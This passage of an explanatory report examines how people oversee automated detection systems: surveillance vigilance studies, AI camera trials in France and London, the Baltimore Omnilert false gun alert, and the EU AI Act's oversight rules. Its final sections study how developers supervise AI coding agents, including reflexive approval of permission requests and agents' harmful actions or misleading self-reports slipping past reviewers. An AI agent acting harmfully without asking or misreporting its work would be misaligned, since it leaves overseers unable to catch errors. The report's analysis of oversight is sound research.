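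Green (1999), in *Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools*, makes the milder claim that most people's attention to the screens falls well below acceptable levels after only 20 minutes. The 95% figure doesn't appear in the passage. Green refers to experiments that Sandia ran for the US Department of Energy about 20 years earlier, but gives no detection rates or number of participants. A revised edition of the guide changed the period to between 30 and 60 minutes and cited published research, including Mackworth's and Tickner and Poulton's. It concluded that people become "very poor" at detecting suspicious events, which is a harsh description of participants who still caught over 70% of signals after two hours.

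The 95% figure may have come from somewhere else. In a discussion on IPVM (2015), a website about video surveillance, a contributor quoted a claim that viewers overlook up to 45% of activity after 12 minutes and up to 95% after 22. The contributor had found it in a 2008 trade article by Robert Moore, who credited a 2002 study in the magazine Security Oz. The contributor noted that the article was promoting software that alerts people so they don't have to watch the cameras. It is plausible that someone repeated the claim secondhand and rounded 22 minutes to 20, but this doesn't prove that the two claims have the same origin.

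Neither version fits the measured results. Suppose a person notices every event for 20 minutes and only 5% after that, and events are evenly spread. Over Mackworth's two hours, that person would catch about 21% of events, but his participants caught about 76%. Over a 90-minute video, the person would catch 26%, about half the share that Donald and colleagues' participants caught. The specialists in that study did best in the last half-hour, when they would have noticed almost nothing under this assumption. The claim about a second monitor does not fit either, because Tickner and Poulton's participants caught more than 80% of events on nine pictures.

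"Activity" is also a poor measure of a guard's work, because a guard who ignores 95% of the gulls, forklifts and passing ferries may be doing the job well.

### Rare events

Real harbours have far fewer events than any of these experiments, and people miss a larger share of rare events. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, a task similar to screening bags at an airport. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

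Some of those misses may have happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But Wolfe and other colleagues later found that in harder searches, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made with uncertain evidence, gives another reason. Suppose each clip leaves the guard with an impression of how suspicious it looks. On a numerical scale, harmless clips average 0 and real events average *d*, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The guard reports every clip above some threshold. If a fraction *p* of clips show real events, and a false alarm costs *k* times as much as a miss, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

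*d*/2 + ln[*k*(1 − *p*)/*p*] ÷ *d*

Suppose *d* is 2 and both errors are equally bad. If half the clips show real events, the best threshold is 1. If only one clip in 100 shows a real event, the best threshold rises to about 3.3. The table shows the results each threshold would give for 1,000 clips, ten of which show real events.

| | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Real events reported | 8.4 | 1.0 |
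| Real events missed | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| False alarms | 157 | 0.5 |
| All errors | 159 | 9.5 |

The guard with the higher threshold makes far fewer errors in total but misses nine events in ten, even though nothing is wrong with the guard's eyesight or effort. Managers encourage this behaviour if they complain as much about a wasted patrol as about a missed intruder. If they treated a miss as 99 times worse than a false alarm, the best threshold would drop back to 1.

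The vigilance decrement may partly be the same effect. Someone who starts a watch expecting frequent events gradually learns that they are rare and wants stronger evidence before reporting one. Some of the drop in detection would then happen because people become less willing to report events, rather than less able to see them.

Real events can make up a much larger share of software's alerts than of the raw footage. In the earlier example of a day with 200 cameras, they made up one clip in 86,400 but about one alert in 11. The guard should therefore be better at recognising a real event among the alerts, though even one in 11 is rare enough to cause some extra misses.

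### Watching with the help of software

Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013) tested how people work with a camera system that does part of the detecting and tracking. They simulated the software, which let them control its accuracy and how much confidence it displayed. They measured participants' reliance on the system and their workload, both by asking them and by giving them a second task at the same time, since people do better on a second task when the first leaves them more attention.

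When the system gave reliable information about its own confidence, participants reported less workload and had more spare mental capacity. Dadashi and colleagues recommend telling operators about both confidence and accuracy. But the benefit depends on the displayed confidence being right, and in Fregosi and colleagues' logic puzzles it often wasn't.

Spare capacity doesn't guarantee better detection either, since a guard could daydream instead of watching other feeds. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engine gauges for faults. Participants were much worse at noticing faults the automation missed when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They noticed most of these faults when monitoring the gauges was their only task. This suggests that people with other work to do, which includes nearly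 every guard, stop checking automation whose reliability is constant.

*Hybrid Security Systems*, a newer study, compared trained and untrained people on surveillance tasks with and without AI assistance. Training improved results in both conditions. Among trained participants, the AI shortened response times, increased hits and reduced misses without changing the number of mistakes. Untrained participants also responded faster and scored more hits with the AI, but they made more mistakes.

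The untrained participants also reported more trust and confidence when they had the AI. Their extra hits may have justified some of that trust and confidence, but their extra mistakes suggest they also accepted some bad alerts. The benefit trained participants reported was a lighter mental load. A harbour that buys detection software to save on training could therefore have guards who trust the software more than trained guards would, but use it less well.

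The design of the display could also help. *Hotspot*, a proposed system for guards who use error-prone detection software, collects the videos with detected events in a central area so that the guard can quickly dismiss false alarms. The original feeds remain visible around it, which gives the guard some chance of seeing an event that the software missed. However, the experiments with many pictures suggest that this chance becomes small as the number of feeds grows.

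### False alarms and the next alert

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied how false alarms affect people's responses to alarms. Participants worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine, depending on the group. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine, answering about a quarter of them when a quarter were genuine. Most of the others answered all of the alarms or none.

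Matching responses in this way is a bad strategy for anyone who can't tell which alarms are genuine. If answering an alarm is worth the effort on average, the best strategy is to answer every alarm. Otherwise, it is to answer none.

On the day with 200 cameras at the harbour, the software raised 191 alerts, of which 18 were real. A guard who opened a random 9% of the alerts would see fewer than two of the day's 20 events, or about 8%. That is not much better than the 5% a guard might catch by watching 16 feeds without the software.

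This also changes the case for making the software less sensitive. In the earlier example, that change halved the false alarms but cut the real alerts from 18 to 16. A guard who opens every alert would see two fewer real events a day. But if the guard matches the share of alerts opened to the share that are real, the guard would open about 16% of alerts, up from before, and see about 2.5 real events a day instead of 1.7. A maker can't choose the best setting without knowing how guards respond to alerts.

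False alarms can also affect what people do when there is no alert. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave people a tracking task and an imperfect automated aid that warned them of system failures. When the aid missed failures, people watched the system more closely. When it raised false alarms, they responded less readily to its warnings and relied on it less when it was silent. False alarms harmed overall performance more than misses did.

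It can be sensible for an overseer to watch more closely when an aid misses things. But these participants could see the system themselves and notice failures the aid had missed, which a guard can't do for feeds that aren't on the screen.

Frequent false alarms don't always make people ignore the next alert. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 warnings of possible aircraft conflicts issued at US air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false warnings responded worse to true ones. Controllers can see the aircraft on their own displays and often know about a conflict before the warning comes, whereas the participants with unreliable alarms had no such evidence. A guard who can open a ten-second clip with one click is closer to the controllers in this respect, as long as there is time to open every clip.

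### Volunteers, staged events and control rooms

Untrained volunteers are a fair substitute for operators in some tasks. Stainer and colleagues cite research in which ordinary people were as good as trained operators at predicting whether a scene in a single video would turn violent. But in Donald and colleagues' study, specialists maintained their performance over 90 minutes and novices didn't, so experiments on volunteers may underestimate how well experienced people monitor screens for long periods.

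Volunteers also lack local knowledge. Stainer and colleagues recorded the eye movements of two police operators in Dundee, Scotland, during morning, afternoon and night shifts. The control room showed about 100 camera feeds on a wall of 47 monitors. Both operators spent more than 90% of each recording looking at a single monitor on their own desk that could show any camera, and one didn't look at the wall at all in two of the three sessions. Both operators chose different cameras at different times of day, watching nightclubs closely at night but seldom in the morning.

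An experiment that gives people nine fixed pictures therefore leaves out one of an operator's main skills, deciding where to look. An operator who knows where fights usually start may catch many more of them than expected from the number of feeds on the screen. But Stainer and colleagues recorded only two people, for 15 minutes in each shift, and measured where they looked rather than what they missed. Choosing cameras by experience also does little to help an operator notice an event in an unusual place, such as a child falling from a pier where nobody has fallen before.

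Experimenters have to stage far more events than a quiet harbour would have, because a participant who sees one event in 90 minutes provides almost no data. Participants also know that something will happen. Both conditions should make detection easier than on an ordinary night. But working operators may learn where to look from a radio call or a colleague's tip, which most experiments leave out. Donald notes that operators also answer phones and do other jobs that take their eyes off the screens. A detection rate from people who only watched therefore can't be applied directly to a working shift.

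## Camera systems in use: alerts, human checks and legal duties

On most shifts, nobody is watching most of the cameras. The French national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras, 20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains, and only a few dozen people to watch them. If 50 of those people were on duty at once, each would have 1,400 cameras to watch. The camera and staffing figures come from the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), an evaluation of AI video monitoring around the 2024 Paris Olympics.

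Some control rooms are unstaffed for part of the day. *Assessing the impact of CCTV* (Gill and Spriggs, 2005) evaluated 13 camera projects for the UK Home Office, with 14 separate systems in places such as car parks, town centres and housing estates. According to a summary by the POP Center, a US source of research for the police, staff monitored some of these systems full time and others for less than 24 hours a day.

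Operators with many cameras mostly use them to check incidents they have already heard about. Île-de-France Mobilités, which organises public transport around Paris, told the French committee that ordinary cameras don't detect events and only let staff check an alarm from elsewhere. For example, a passenger reports a man on the tracks, and an operator finds him on a screen. With AI monitoring, the alarm can come from the camera feed itself.

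### From the camera to the patrol

The software can work with ordinary cameras. For a trial at Willesden Green station on the London Underground, Transport for London (TfL) connected it to all the station's existing cameras, according to PoliticsHome's *Test tube*.

Someone first has to set up the software for each camera by outlining the area to watch and choosing what should raise an alert there. At the harbour, a manager might outline the end of a pier and ask for an alert whenever a person enters it between ten at night and six in the morning. This rule is fixed, but the software must be able to recognise a person to apply it. Its makers train it to do this on many short clips, each labelled to show whether it contains what the software should detect. Other tasks, such as detecting a fall, depend almost entirely on patterns learned from those clips.

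When the software detects something, the operator gets an alert with the event type, camera and time. The operator looks at the picture, decides whether the event is real and whether it matters, and then sends a patrol or does nothing.

The products France tested didn't mark the part of the picture that had set off the alert, so operators sometimes had to search for it. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred its staff to look at the picture without being influenced by one. Leaving out the marker is a reasonable precaution against automation bias, but an operator who can't find the cause of an alert may dismiss a real event.

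Setup mistakes can cause many errors later. Camera pictures are flat, so a person standing safely on a platform can seem to be on the track because their head and chest overlap the rails. If someone knocks the camera, the outline marking the monitored area no longer covers the right place. The Paris police concluded that cameras used for AI must stay fixed, because turning or zooming one disrupts detection. Fixing them gives operators less freedom to look around, which police operators in Dundee did a great deal.

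### The Paris Olympics

A French law of May 2023 allowed the police, transport companies and towns to try such software at large sporting, cultural and recreational events until 31 March 2025. The law did not allow facial recognition, and the software could look only for situations on a fixed list, such as people entering a forbidden area. The software did not keep learning once in use. The four organisations that took part were the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the town of Cannes.

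The table shows results that the Comité d'évaluation collected from three of them. The last column gives the precision, the share of alerts that were correct.

| Organisation and period | Task | Alerts | Correct alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Person in a forbidden area | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| RATP, Olympics | Overcrowding | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 22% |
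| SNCF, six events | Person in a forbidden area | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Overcrowding | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Movement in the wrong direction | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 4 | 57% |

Some of these alerts count as correct even though they are not relevant. For example, an alert about a maintenance worker who is authorised to be on the track counts as a correct detection of a person in a forbidden area. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects and counted 102 as correct, but 81 of those were cleaning equipment. It considered only 21 of the 270 relevant. Station furniture caused most of the false alarms, and reflections, puddles and light caused others. The software sometimes flagged people who were sitting still, particularly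 homeless people, as abandoned objects.

The software failed almost completely at detecting fallen people and fires. The Paris police gave up on fall detection before the operational phase because the software confused a person with any object of about the same size. In Cannes, it flagged the pavement as a person on the ground. Headlights, flashing emergency lights, illuminated signs and the glare on fountains at sunset all set off false fire alerts.

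These failures matter for Stanton's example of a child falling into a harbour. The products were much better at detecting that someone had crossed a line than that something had happened to them. Harbour staff could draw the line along the edge of the quay, but people standing near the edge would also set off alerts, because in a flat picture they can appear to have crossed it.

There is too little evidence to judge the alerts for crowd movements. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics, and SNCF recorded only two. An operator who saw no alert could not tell whether the crowd was calm or the threshold was too high.

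Few alerts led anyone to act. RATP passed 14 of its Olympic alerts, less than 1%, to its security control room. Over the whole experiment, the Comité d'évaluation counts eight interventions that would not have happened without the AI, one by the Paris police and seven by SNCF. One of SNCF's interventions followed an alert about a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. In Cannes, officers went to a funfair after a weapon alert and found a blunt katana that someone had won at a stall.

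The committee attributes this partly to the unusually large number of police officers, soldiers, transport staff and volunteers at the Games, who would have seen most incidents anyway. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it covered a large uninhabited island with no permanent patrols. SNCF argues that the software would have led to far more interventions in a normal period, which may be true, but the experiment can't confirm it.

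SNCF also chose not to use the software in stations where nobody could respond quickly. Even an accurate alert won't help a person crossing the tracks if the nearest officer is several minutes away, so a camera system allows real oversight only where someone can respond in time.

### Too many alerts in Cannes

The software can also produce more alerts than a person can check. During the Cannes film festival, it raised 37,194 alerts, and the operators dealt with 25,639 of them. None required anyone to go to the scene.

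The town had one municipal police officer on duty at a time to handle alerts, around the clock. If the system ran for all 12 days of the festival, an alert arrived about every 28 seconds, and the officer dealt with one about every 40 seconds. Nobody handled the other 11,555 alerts, so even a correct alert had almost a one in three chance of going unchecked.

At later events, Cannes used lower cameras, spent longer setting up the software and raised the alert thresholds. The officers, who had found the first trial discouraging, were satisfied with the new version, but Cannes did not measure whether the higher thresholds also caused more misses.

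The Paris police complained of a different problem. Their software made no sound when it raised an alert, so an officer had to keep watching the screen where alerts appeared. Over a long shift, this is as hard to do attentively as watching the cameras themselves.

### What the French trials measured

The organisations rarely measured misses. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly suggested that they check samples of footage, but only some did, and only occasionally.

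SNCF searched its incident reports for events that the software should have detected and found none. This is weak evidence that the software missed nothing, because an incident that no one noticed would not be in the reports. SNCF also found that none of the cameras set to detect overcrowding could have seen the overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024. The software therefore gave passengers there no protection, although it didn't fail at its task on those cameras.

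The Paris police made no such checks on their own initiative. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software flagged two police patrols that entered the detection area. When the committee asked, the police confirmed that no other patrols had entered the area. This is a good result, but software that caught only half of all patrols would still catch both in one case out of four.

The committee had wanted staff to stage abandoned objects, fires and intrusions in front of working cameras. The state did have a national laboratory test five products on specially made footage before awarding the contracts, but results in real stations and streets differed. Distance, rain, darkness and cameras mounted too high made detection worse.

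In Cannes, the software failed to detect some of the guns police carried at the festival, particularly those held close to the body. At a later event, it detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol. Staff knew the officers were armed, so they could recognise a miss when no alert came, much as in a staged test. But there were too few such cases to calculate a detection rate.

Five of SNCF's six video operators nevertheless wanted the trials to continue, and one said the false alarms didn't bother him because he always understood the reason for them. A Paris police officer said the system was perhaps the future, but not the present. These opinions may be fair assessments of the alerts, but they can't show that the operators' trust was calibrated, because the operators didn't know how much the software had missed.

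A 2025 report for the French Sénat found the results too limited and incomplete to justify either keeping the system permanently or dropping it. Dumortier (2026) notes in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* that members of parliament and the evaluation committee agreed that the software had not contributed significantly to the security of the Games. The French government has still not abandoned the idea, and an Assemblée nationale opinion on the bill for the 2030 Winter Games discusses using algorithmic video there too.

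### Willesden Green

The London trial ran from October 2022 to September 2023. Transport for London tested 11 algorithms on people using the station and recorded more than 44,000 alerts, 19,000 of which went to station staff in real time, according to Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras*.

An article reposted under the title *AI CCTV analysis at Willesden Green* reports that more than 26,000 alerts concerned fare evasion. TfL staff had reviewed several hours of footage by hand and labelled people who jumped over the barriers, crawled under them or followed someone else through. They later had to change the settings because the software was counting children as fare dodgers.

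Aggression was harder to detect, so TfL used raised arms as a substitute, on the theory that people often raise them during aggressive incidents. The software could detect every pair of raised arms in the station and still miss most aggression, since people can threaten each other without raising their arms. It would also flag someone waving to a friend. Its accuracy at detecting raised arms would therefore be a poor measure of how well it detected aggression.

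The 44,000 alerts measure the system's output, but not how many events it missed. The fare evasion count is also hard to use without knowing how many people evaded fares.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software called Omnilert to search images from their cameras for guns. The schools have 9,500 cameras, according to *IG says no bias found*, a Baltimore Banner report on the state's investigation. The district bought the system in 2023 under a three-year, $2.6 million contract.

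On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged the packet of Doritos he was holding as a possible gun. The alert had a confidence rating of 90%, according to the students' later legal complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. An Omnilert employee looked at the picture and approved the alert.

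The alert went out at 7:04 pm to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the county police. Under the rules, trained safety staff decided whether to validate an alert and call the police, or cancel it. Others at the school received the alert only for their information.

Two school safety officials and a police sergeant reviewed the picture and cancelled the alert between 7:05 and 7:06, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) and the complaint. They were right to cancel it, and they took about two minutes. According to the complaint, the system automatically sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert.

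At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. The complaint alleges that she opened the original alert, took a screenshot and sent it to him. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local police station. The first officers arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Several police cars followed, and with guns drawn, officers handcuffed and searched the four boys. They found no gun.

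What the principal knew is still not entirely clear. The state's inspector general for education found that she had not seen the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, but the students' lawyer says she overrode it. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the students accuse the company, the school authorities and the police of violating their rights. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

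WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* shows that some officers at the scene doubted the alert. The lawsuit claims that the officers had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before they drew their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The alert had reached them as a report of an armed person, rather than as a picture that three officials had already judged harmless.

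The people who reviewed the alert did almost everything a human check is supposed to do. They disagreed with the software and the Omnilert employee, and they had the authority to cancel the alert. But cancelling an alert didn't withdraw the picture from the other recipients or stop them from calling the police. The inspector general also found that the school system loses control of an alert once the police become involved.

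Sending alerts to more people can lead to more unnecessary police responses. As an invented example, suppose a school system cancels 5,000 false alerts, each of which also went to 12 people outside the review. If each person overlooks a cancellation and calls the police once in 10,000 times, there will be about six unnecessary police responses. With four extra recipients instead of 12, there would be about two.

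Sending alerts to fewer people also has a disadvantage, because a principal who recognised a real gun might be the only person able to correct reviewers who had cancelled the alert. The inspector general recommended that the schools reconsider how many people receive alerts and train staff and police twice a year. It would also help to show the cancellation across the original picture and send anyone who disagrees back to the reviewers, with a direct line to the police for anyone who can see a gun.

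Omnilert said in response to the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The superintendent at the time had defended the software, saying it did what it was supposed to do, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. That is correct if the software's purpose is only to send possible guns to people for review. But the district bought it to make students safer, and the arrangements for human review were part of the system the district put into use.

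### Guns, crisps and missing figures

The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts had required anyone to contact the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes this as 99% false positives. The two figures may not be equivalent, because a correct alert, such as one about a security guard's gun, might not require a call to the police. Either way, a recipient who has seen hundreds of harmless pictures has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

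If the 90% rating on the Doritos alert was meant as the chance that the object was a gun, it is hard to reconcile with those figures. It might instead measure how closely the object resembled the guns in the training pictures. One rating can't show whether the scores are calibrated, but the district could find out by collecting all the alerts rated about 90% and counting how many showed a real gun.

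Those findings cover the alerts but don't include a rate for missed guns. A different system in neighbouring Baltimore City shows why that rate is needed. The city's high schools use scanners at their entrances rather than cameras, and about 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning set off an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. Nearly all of these alerts are for items such as laptops and drink cans.

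The scanners found no weapons in the last school year and one BB gun in the following one. A school official suggested that the scanners were deterring people from bringing weapons, but they could also have missed weapons. Having someone periodically carry a dummy weapon through the entrance would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### What the EU AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires makers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit those risks, the system's autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

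The article lists what the person in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

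Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The French trials were separate from this law, but they show what some of these requirements would mean in a control room. SNCF's operators couldn't switch off a camera that kept producing false alarms unless someone from the interior ministry was present, so they had no practical way to interrupt it. The missing marker on the picture made alerts harder to interpret. RATP's operators had about an hour of training on the software, and the Paris police had about two. That may be enough to learn the controls, but the limit operators most need to understand is which events the software misses, and no trainer could have given them reliable figures for those.

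Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. At least two people with suitable competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where two checks are considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception covers some of the cases where a mistake could do the most harm.

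A second check can greatly reduce the number of false matches that are confirmed. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If both must confirm a match and their errors are independent, they will confirm 1% of false matches but reject 19% of true ones. In practice, both checkers see the same blurred picture, so their errors will often coincide and the improvement will be smaller.

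In Baltimore County, safety officials corrected the first check by rejecting a picture that the Omnilert employee had approved. A rule requiring two confirmations would have blocked the alert at that stage. It would not have stopped the principal from forwarding the picture unless it also applied to her and to the police.

Much ordinary camera software may fall outside Article 14. The law classes remote biometric identification as high-risk, along with certain uses in policing, education, critical infrastructure and other fields. Software that only reports that somebody has entered the water does not identify anyone, so a harbour would have to check whether its use is on the list. Failing to detect a child can be as serious as misidentifying someone, but the law classifies systems by their use rather than by how hard their errors are to see.

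The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. The National Law Review reported both new dates in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

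### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green argues that rules of this kind require people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which experiments suggest they often can't do. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they generally assume people have this ability. Some of the policies prohibit fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

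His second objection is that a rule that doesn't work can be worse than none. It may reassure the public about a flawed system and help an agency justify buying it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it. After the Kenwood incident, the company and the superintendent came close to this when both said the software had worked properly and pointed to the human review that followed.

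The experiments on advice support part of his first objection. People given an AI's help usually did worse than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better. Knowing about automation bias seems a particularly weak safeguard, because someone who knows about it may still have no way to tell which of the next 50 alerts is wrong. But people sometimes oversee AI well. The Baltimore County reviewers recognised a packet of crisps within two minutes, and the trivia teams did better with AI advice than a perfect judge of which AI to believe would have.

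Supporters of oversight rules can reply that Article 14 first requires the maker to design a system that people can oversee, rather than simply telling people to be careful, and that a regulator could ask for proof. Between the festival and the Christmas market, Cannes made the officers' task much more manageable by changing cameras, settings and working arrangements rather than asking them to concentrate harder.

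This reply holds only if someone tests the whole arrangement. An agency could stage events in front of the cameras to measure how many the system misses, and mix staged alerts with real ones to see whether operators judge them correctly. It could also run a drill in which the reviewers cancel a false alert while an observer checks whether anyone still sends a patrol. Such a drill at Kenwood might have exposed the problem with cancellations before anyone pointed a gun at a student.

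Ben Green similarly proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to approve the algorithm. This goes further than Article 14, which sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Under his approach, a harbour could not list its guards as the safeguard against falls the software misses if the guards can't spot those falls either. It would have to show that the software detects enough falls by itself, or protect people another way, such as with railings.

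## Records of people supervising AI agents

A developer who runs several AI agents has a job much like the harbour guard's. A coding agent might read a company's files, change some of them, run tests and write a summary of what it did.

If a developer has ten agents running and each takes an action every 30 seconds, the agents take 1,200 actions an hour. The developer would have three seconds to read each one, even if they did nothing else. Like the guard, the developer can look at only a small share of the work. An agent's request for permission is like an alert, and a harmful action it takes without asking is like a miss.

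### Where the comparison fails

A developer supervising ten agents may have to follow ten different jobs, whereas a break-in looks much the same on any security camera. The developer has to remember how payments work to judge one agent's change to the payments page, then switch to thinking about the customer database to judge another's work.

An agent's mistakes can also look like good work. Even after opening the right file, a developer may see tidy code that passes its tests and not notice that it charges some customers twice. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) describe how a large supply of plausible output gives people more to verify, and how errors can spread because one agent's output often becomes another's input. Their paper reviews earlier research and has no usage data, so it can't show how often these problems occur.

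People often judge an agent's work by a report the agent wrote itself. A coding agent usually ends with a summary, and a busy developer may read nothing else. If the agent misunderstood the task, the summary will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

In other ways the developer is better off than the guard. The developer chose the task, so they know roughly what should happen, and they can often undo a bad change. An agent can also stop and ask for clarification, though it won't if it is wrong and shows no sign of doubt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's AI model, Claude, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it.

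### Approving and interrupting

At the time of that study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless users told it not to. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

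Anthropic thinks these users changed how they supervise as they gained experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. If so, they have learned when to trust the agent, but they may instead have tired of its requests for approval and stopped looking. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical of the same figures, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

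The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than it seems. New users can object to an action by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption, so experienced users may just be making the same objections later. Many interruptions also don't correct a mistake. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Others came from users who had already got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

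Experienced users may also have been keener on the agent, and trusted it more, from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged at least five a day.

Among Anthropic's own staff, however, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this fall as progress, as it does the rise in interruptions. It may be right in both cases, but if a rise and a fall can both be progress, a count of interruptions or interventions can't measure oversight.

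People were also less involved in harder work. In systems that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds. But hard tasks warrant more checking under the rule for when a check is worthwhile, if they go wrong more often and a check is still likely to find the error.

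### Accepting 97% of requests

Anthropic's undated engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic concluded that many users were approving requests by reflex.

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a user is supervising an agent carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user should refuse 30 of them. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 and a careless user who refuses 30 at random both accept 97%, but the careless user catches only about one of the bad requests. To tell the two users apart, someone has to know which requests were bad.

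Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, because a person can compare it with what they wanted. But people may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

Anthropic also ran a staged test, which is more informative. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

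Some of that decline may reflect who reached 50 requests, since people who approve quickly get through more. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. But ordinary users have far longer to form a habit, since they spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to Anthropic.

The test is good evidence that people approving one request after another don't read them all. It doesn't cover the monitoring that Anthropic described in February, where an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in. To test that, researchers could make the agent go wrong partway through a run and count how many users stop it before it does damage. They would need to test the same people as beginners and again after several hundred sessions, and include runs where nothing goes wrong.

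Users who have learned when to trust the agent should catch more of the staged errors as they gain experience, without stopping more good runs, while users who have stopped looking should catch fewer, even if they interrupt more often overall. Ordinary records could also help, since a user who approves a 200-word command in half a second hasn't read it, whatever their reasons for trusting the agent.

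Most of these records come from the company that sells the agent. In February, Anthropic argued that experienced users who approved actions automatically were probably still monitoring the agent. In August, it argued that users who approved actions by hand often did so without reading. Both claims may be true, since they concern different habits, but both favour a product that asks for approval less often. Outside researchers have begun to get some access. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

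### Twice as many changes to review

Some of the best evidence from outside the AI companies comes from a software company that buys their tools. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company shared its records but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of accepted code changes per engineer.

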